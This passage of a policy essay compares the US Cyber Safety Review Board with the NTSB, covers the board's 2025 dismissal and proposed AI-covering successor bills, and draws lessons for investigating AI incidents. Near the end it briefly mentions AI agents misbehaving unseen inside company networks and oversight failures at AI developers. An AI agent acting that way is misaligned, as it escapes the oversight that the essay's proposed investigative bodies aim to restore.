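Knake and colleagues had warned that voluntary cooperation might work for a famous incident but would fail for most others. They wanted the board to be separate from regulators, as the NTSB is, and to have the power to issue subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence), a published manual and its own investigators. They thought investigating a large attack on one company's network might take a dozen forensic specialists several months. The actual board was very different from both their proposal and the NTSB, its model.

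| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An act of Congress | An executive order |
| Members | Five, full-time, confirmed by the Senate | Up to 20, with other jobs in government or industry |
| Staff | About 400 | No full-time investigators |
| Who chooses the cases? | The law and the NTSB itself | The president, the homeland security secretary or the head of the government's cyber defence agency, CISA |
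| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | No |
| Place in government | Separate from the regulator | Inside the Department of Homeland Security, with CISA paying for it |
| Output | 1,436 reports in 2025 | Three reports in about three years |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because many NTSB reports concern small aircraft and need far less work than a study of Microsoft. But the Harvard report had estimated that a board investigating every attack that cost $20 million or more would have about ten cases a year.

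Another problem was that some members worked for competitors of the companies under review. Wheeler compared this to having the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive investigate a crash. She wanted an independent board to have subpoena power, but not this one, because companies could have used it against rivals.

DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) asked Congress for some of what the board lacked, namely permanent staff and the power to issue subpoenas. Only the board's government members would have voted on when to use that power. The bill also gave companies a sensible incentive to cooperate, because regulators could not have punished a company on the basis of evidence it gave voluntarily but could have used evidence obtained by subpoena. Congress didn't pass the bill, which would still have left the board inside the department with part-time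 members.

### Dismissed in the middle of a case

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes a memo that gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason. The dismissals ended the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to China had got into at least nine telecoms companies.

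The members took much of the board's experience with them. One told Axios that the board had needed a few years to work out how to run an investigation (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the previous spring, expected any successors to start the case from scratch, because notes don't convey everything people said in an interview. The NTSB is harder to stop in this way. President Trump dismissed one of its members in May 2025, but its staff kept investigating.

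Some critics of the board did not want it to return unchanged. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked for a review of its structure first. MeriTalk quotes his complaint that it lacked the NTSB's independence, transparency and powers. His description is fair, but it supports strengthening the board more than leaving it empty.

The board still has no members. Its absence became more noticeable in November 2026, when Microsoft's email, the FAA's air traffic network, banking services at JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency all failed within six days. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reports that officials had not linked any of the failures to hackers. Each organisation has explained its own failure, but no federal agency has published a study of all four. Rosenzweig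 (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, wants an independent body to investigate the suspicion that a rush to patch flaws found by AI contributed to the failures. The old board might not have investigated them, since it never reviewed an accidental outage.

Two bills would create a successor that also covers AI. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September, proposes an independent board with subpoena power. According to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the board would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies such as OpenAI. A bipartisan bill introduced in the House on 17 November would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, where the old board was. That would make it easier to set up than Markey's board, but less independent. Both bills are in committee and will lapse on 3 January unless Congress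 passes them first.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Cybersecurity is the closest of these cases to AI. The companies are similar, sometimes the same, and have the same fear of lawsuits. In both fields, attackers may read whatever an investigator publishes. Knake and colleagues point out that a cyberattack leaves no crash site, so a board may never hear of it unless somebody reports it. The same is true of an AI agent that misbehaves inside a company's own network. An AI board without subpoena power could probably investigate a scandal as public as the break-in at Hugging Face, but might learn little about less public failures.

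Hospital reporting shows the risk of collecting more reports than people can handle. AI developers' automatic monitors can produce far more reports than nurses can. Language models can read them all, so an AI scheme needn't run out of readers as an English hospital scheme would have, but it could still run out of investigators. Before inviting reports, the organisers should decide how many cases they can investigate properly each year and how to choose them. They should also tell each reporter what happened next, which takes little effort.

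The surgical evidence applies less directly to the companies that train frontier models. Ontario had to change the habits of thousands of people in 101 hospitals. Only a few companies train frontier models, and an inspector could watch all of them at work. The many businesses that build products on those models are more like Ontario's hospitals. If a government orders them all to complete a safety checklist, many will probably fill it in without changing how they work.

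Because hospitals count deaths, researchers could discover that surgical checklists in Ontario had achieved little, even though staff almost always filled them out. AI developers have no similar count, so a checklist that didn't work could stay in use for years. They can partly compensate by having software do some of the checking, such as automatically blocking a hacking test if the test machine can reach the internet. But software can't replace the conversation a surgical team needs to have, or the one engineers need to have about whether the test is worth running.
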